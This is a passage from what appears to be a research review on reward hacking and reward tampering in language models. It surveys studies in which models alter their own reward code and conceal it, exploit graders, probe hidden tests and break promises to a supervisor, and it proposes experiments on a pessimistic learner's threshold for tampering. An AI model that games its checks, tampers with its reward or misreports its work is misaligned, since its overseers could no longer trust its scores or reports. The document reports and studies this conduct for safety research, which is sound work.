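Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) describes the first known case of a language model going from milder gaming to altering its own reward without being trained to do so. The company trained a model in a series of settings that rewarded increasingly serious cheating, first agreeing with a user's political views and later making false entries in a checklist. In the last setting, where Anthropic did not train the model, it had access to the code that determined its reward.

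The model altered its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials and hid the change in seven of them. A model trained only to be helpful never altered its reward in 100,000 trials. Training the model not to flatter users greatly reduced the rate, but not to zero, and training it to be harmless made no significant difference. Anthropic stresses that the setting was artificial, since the company had deliberately rewarded dishonesty, told the model it was in training and given it a private space for planning.

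*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) also cautions that such training may not arise naturally, but interprets the low rate as a sign that the model rarely generalised that far, not that it lacked the ability. The study is mainly evidence about behaviour, because these 45 cases could come from a model that has learned to cheat wherever it can or from one that calculates that a higher reward is worth having.

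Later studies looked for cheating in models without first training them to cheat. *EvilGenie* (2025) found reward hacking in all three commercial coding agents it examined, and found it far more often when the problem was ambiguous. The rate fell over time among Anthropic's reasoning models. This decline does not show whether the models' motives changed, because a more capable model may have less need to cheat.

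In *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), which did not test OpenAI's GPT models, nearly every model tried to find an answer instead of working it out, mostly on the hardest problems. The paper attributes this to a shortcut that models learned in training environments where answers were available and still use where they are not. If this is right, some cheating is a habit rather than a plan based on expected reward. Pessimism might have little effect on such a habit, because it only changes how a learner values its plans.

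*OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering projects, recorded attempts to exploit the scoring in 38 of 2,912 trials with fourteen models, or 1.3%. The model with the highest rate, 5.3%, was in the middle of the ranking, so the attempts were not confined to the weakest models. Tampering with the grader never raised a score, because the grader worked from its own clean copy of the code. This shows the value of a secure reward channel against present models, but not what a model would do if it were confident that it could get past the protection.

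*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) finds that research still lacks a theory of when and why models cheat. It cites ImpossibleBench, a 2025 benchmark whose tests contradict the written instructions, so a model can pass them all only by breaking a rule. Passing such a task clearly shows that the model cheated but doesn't explain why.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

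When a grader rewards what developers want, a model that follows the developers' intentions behaves the same as one that pursues the grader's approval. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two by changing what a model believes about the grader. They train two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy learns that OpenAI's automatic grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while the company's leadership demands honesty, and the other learns the reverse.

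The researchers tested an early and a late version from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Both versions took a coding task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version | Believed that the grader rewards finishing | Believed that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
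|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was much more sensitive to its beliefs about the grader, and a second task that tempted the model to falsify reports gave a similar result. The differences in rates between the two beliefs are more informative than the rates themselves, because reading so much about honesty seems to have made the early version more honest under both.

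Højmark and colleagues also used preferences with no moral content, such as single or double quotation marks in code. On average across 14 coding tests, the grader's influence grew during training, while the balance between users, the company's leadership and an invented European law changed much less. An open model that others had trained to exploit its rewards was also more sensitive to the grader's preference than the original model. In one such test, it shifted towards that preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original.

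To check the method, the researchers trained models to favour a known party and tested whether the method could identify it. It usually could. The exception was a model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. The researchers attribute this to incomplete training and to the original model's existing preference for the grader, but the result still makes a small shift towards the grader weak evidence that a model favours it.

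This study provides the strongest evidence of the group on both beliefs and motives, because the researchers changed the model's beliefs and observed the effect on its choices. At least in this training run, the results support Cohen's expectation that reinforcement learning can produce models that pursue reward. Turner's objection still applies to models whose behaviour does not depend on such beliefs. The method also cannot distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to avoid being changed. A model that breaks a promise to satisfy its grader is not tampering, because it does not interfere with the reward channel.

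Højmark and colleagues also cite an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to uncover information about a task's hidden tests. This is evidence of what the model did, but not of why. Anthropic has also monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8, and found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. Researchers might eventually use such internal measurements to estimate how confident a trained model is about its reward.

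### How to test the confidence threshold

Højmark and colleagues compared two opposite beliefs. To test the confidence threshold, researchers would need to try many degrees of confidence between those two, in a setting where the learner could alter its reward. The simplest subject would be a small learner with explicit proximal and distal models. Researchers would vary the weight of the proximal model and, separately, $\beta$, while keeping the value of honest work, the loss from a failed test and the risk of detection fixed. They would compare this learner with one that averages over its models.

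For the original office illustration, with a discount of 0.99 and no other world-models, the theory makes these predictions:

| Weight of the proximal model | Averaging learner | Pessimistic learner, $\beta=0.95$ | Pessimistic learner, $\beta=0.98$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | Works honestly | Works honestly | Works honestly |
| 0.60 | Tests tampering | Works honestly | Works honestly |
| 0.96 | Tests tampering | Tampers | Works honestly |
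| 0.99 | Tests tampering | Tampers | Tampers |

If tampering started abruptly when the weight passed $\beta$, that would support the theory. A gradual increase would suggest that the learner's approximations blur the threshold. The experiment could also offer the learner a mentor. Under Cohen and Hutter's query rule, the learner would not ask for help in any case where the table predicts that a pessimistic learner tampers.

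At much higher values of $\beta$, researchers would also have to vary whether the learner's history already included an altered score. Otherwise the learner might refrain from tampering only because no score had been altered before, and the experiment would be testing a different safeguard.

Researchers could vary a language model's confidence by mixing, in different proportions, documents stating that an altered score counts as reward and documents stating that only the overseers' real judgement does. They would have to measure this confidence separately from the tampering, for instance through the model's predictions of how various scoring errors would affect its reward. Inferring confidence from the tampering would make the explanation circular. They would also need to give the model a pessimistic decision rule, such as taking the minimum of several reward estimates, and compare its choices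 with and without an estimate based on the distal model.

Such an experiment could require very many trials. At the rate of tampering in Anthropic's study, a researcher who ran 1,000 trials would see none about a quarter of the time.
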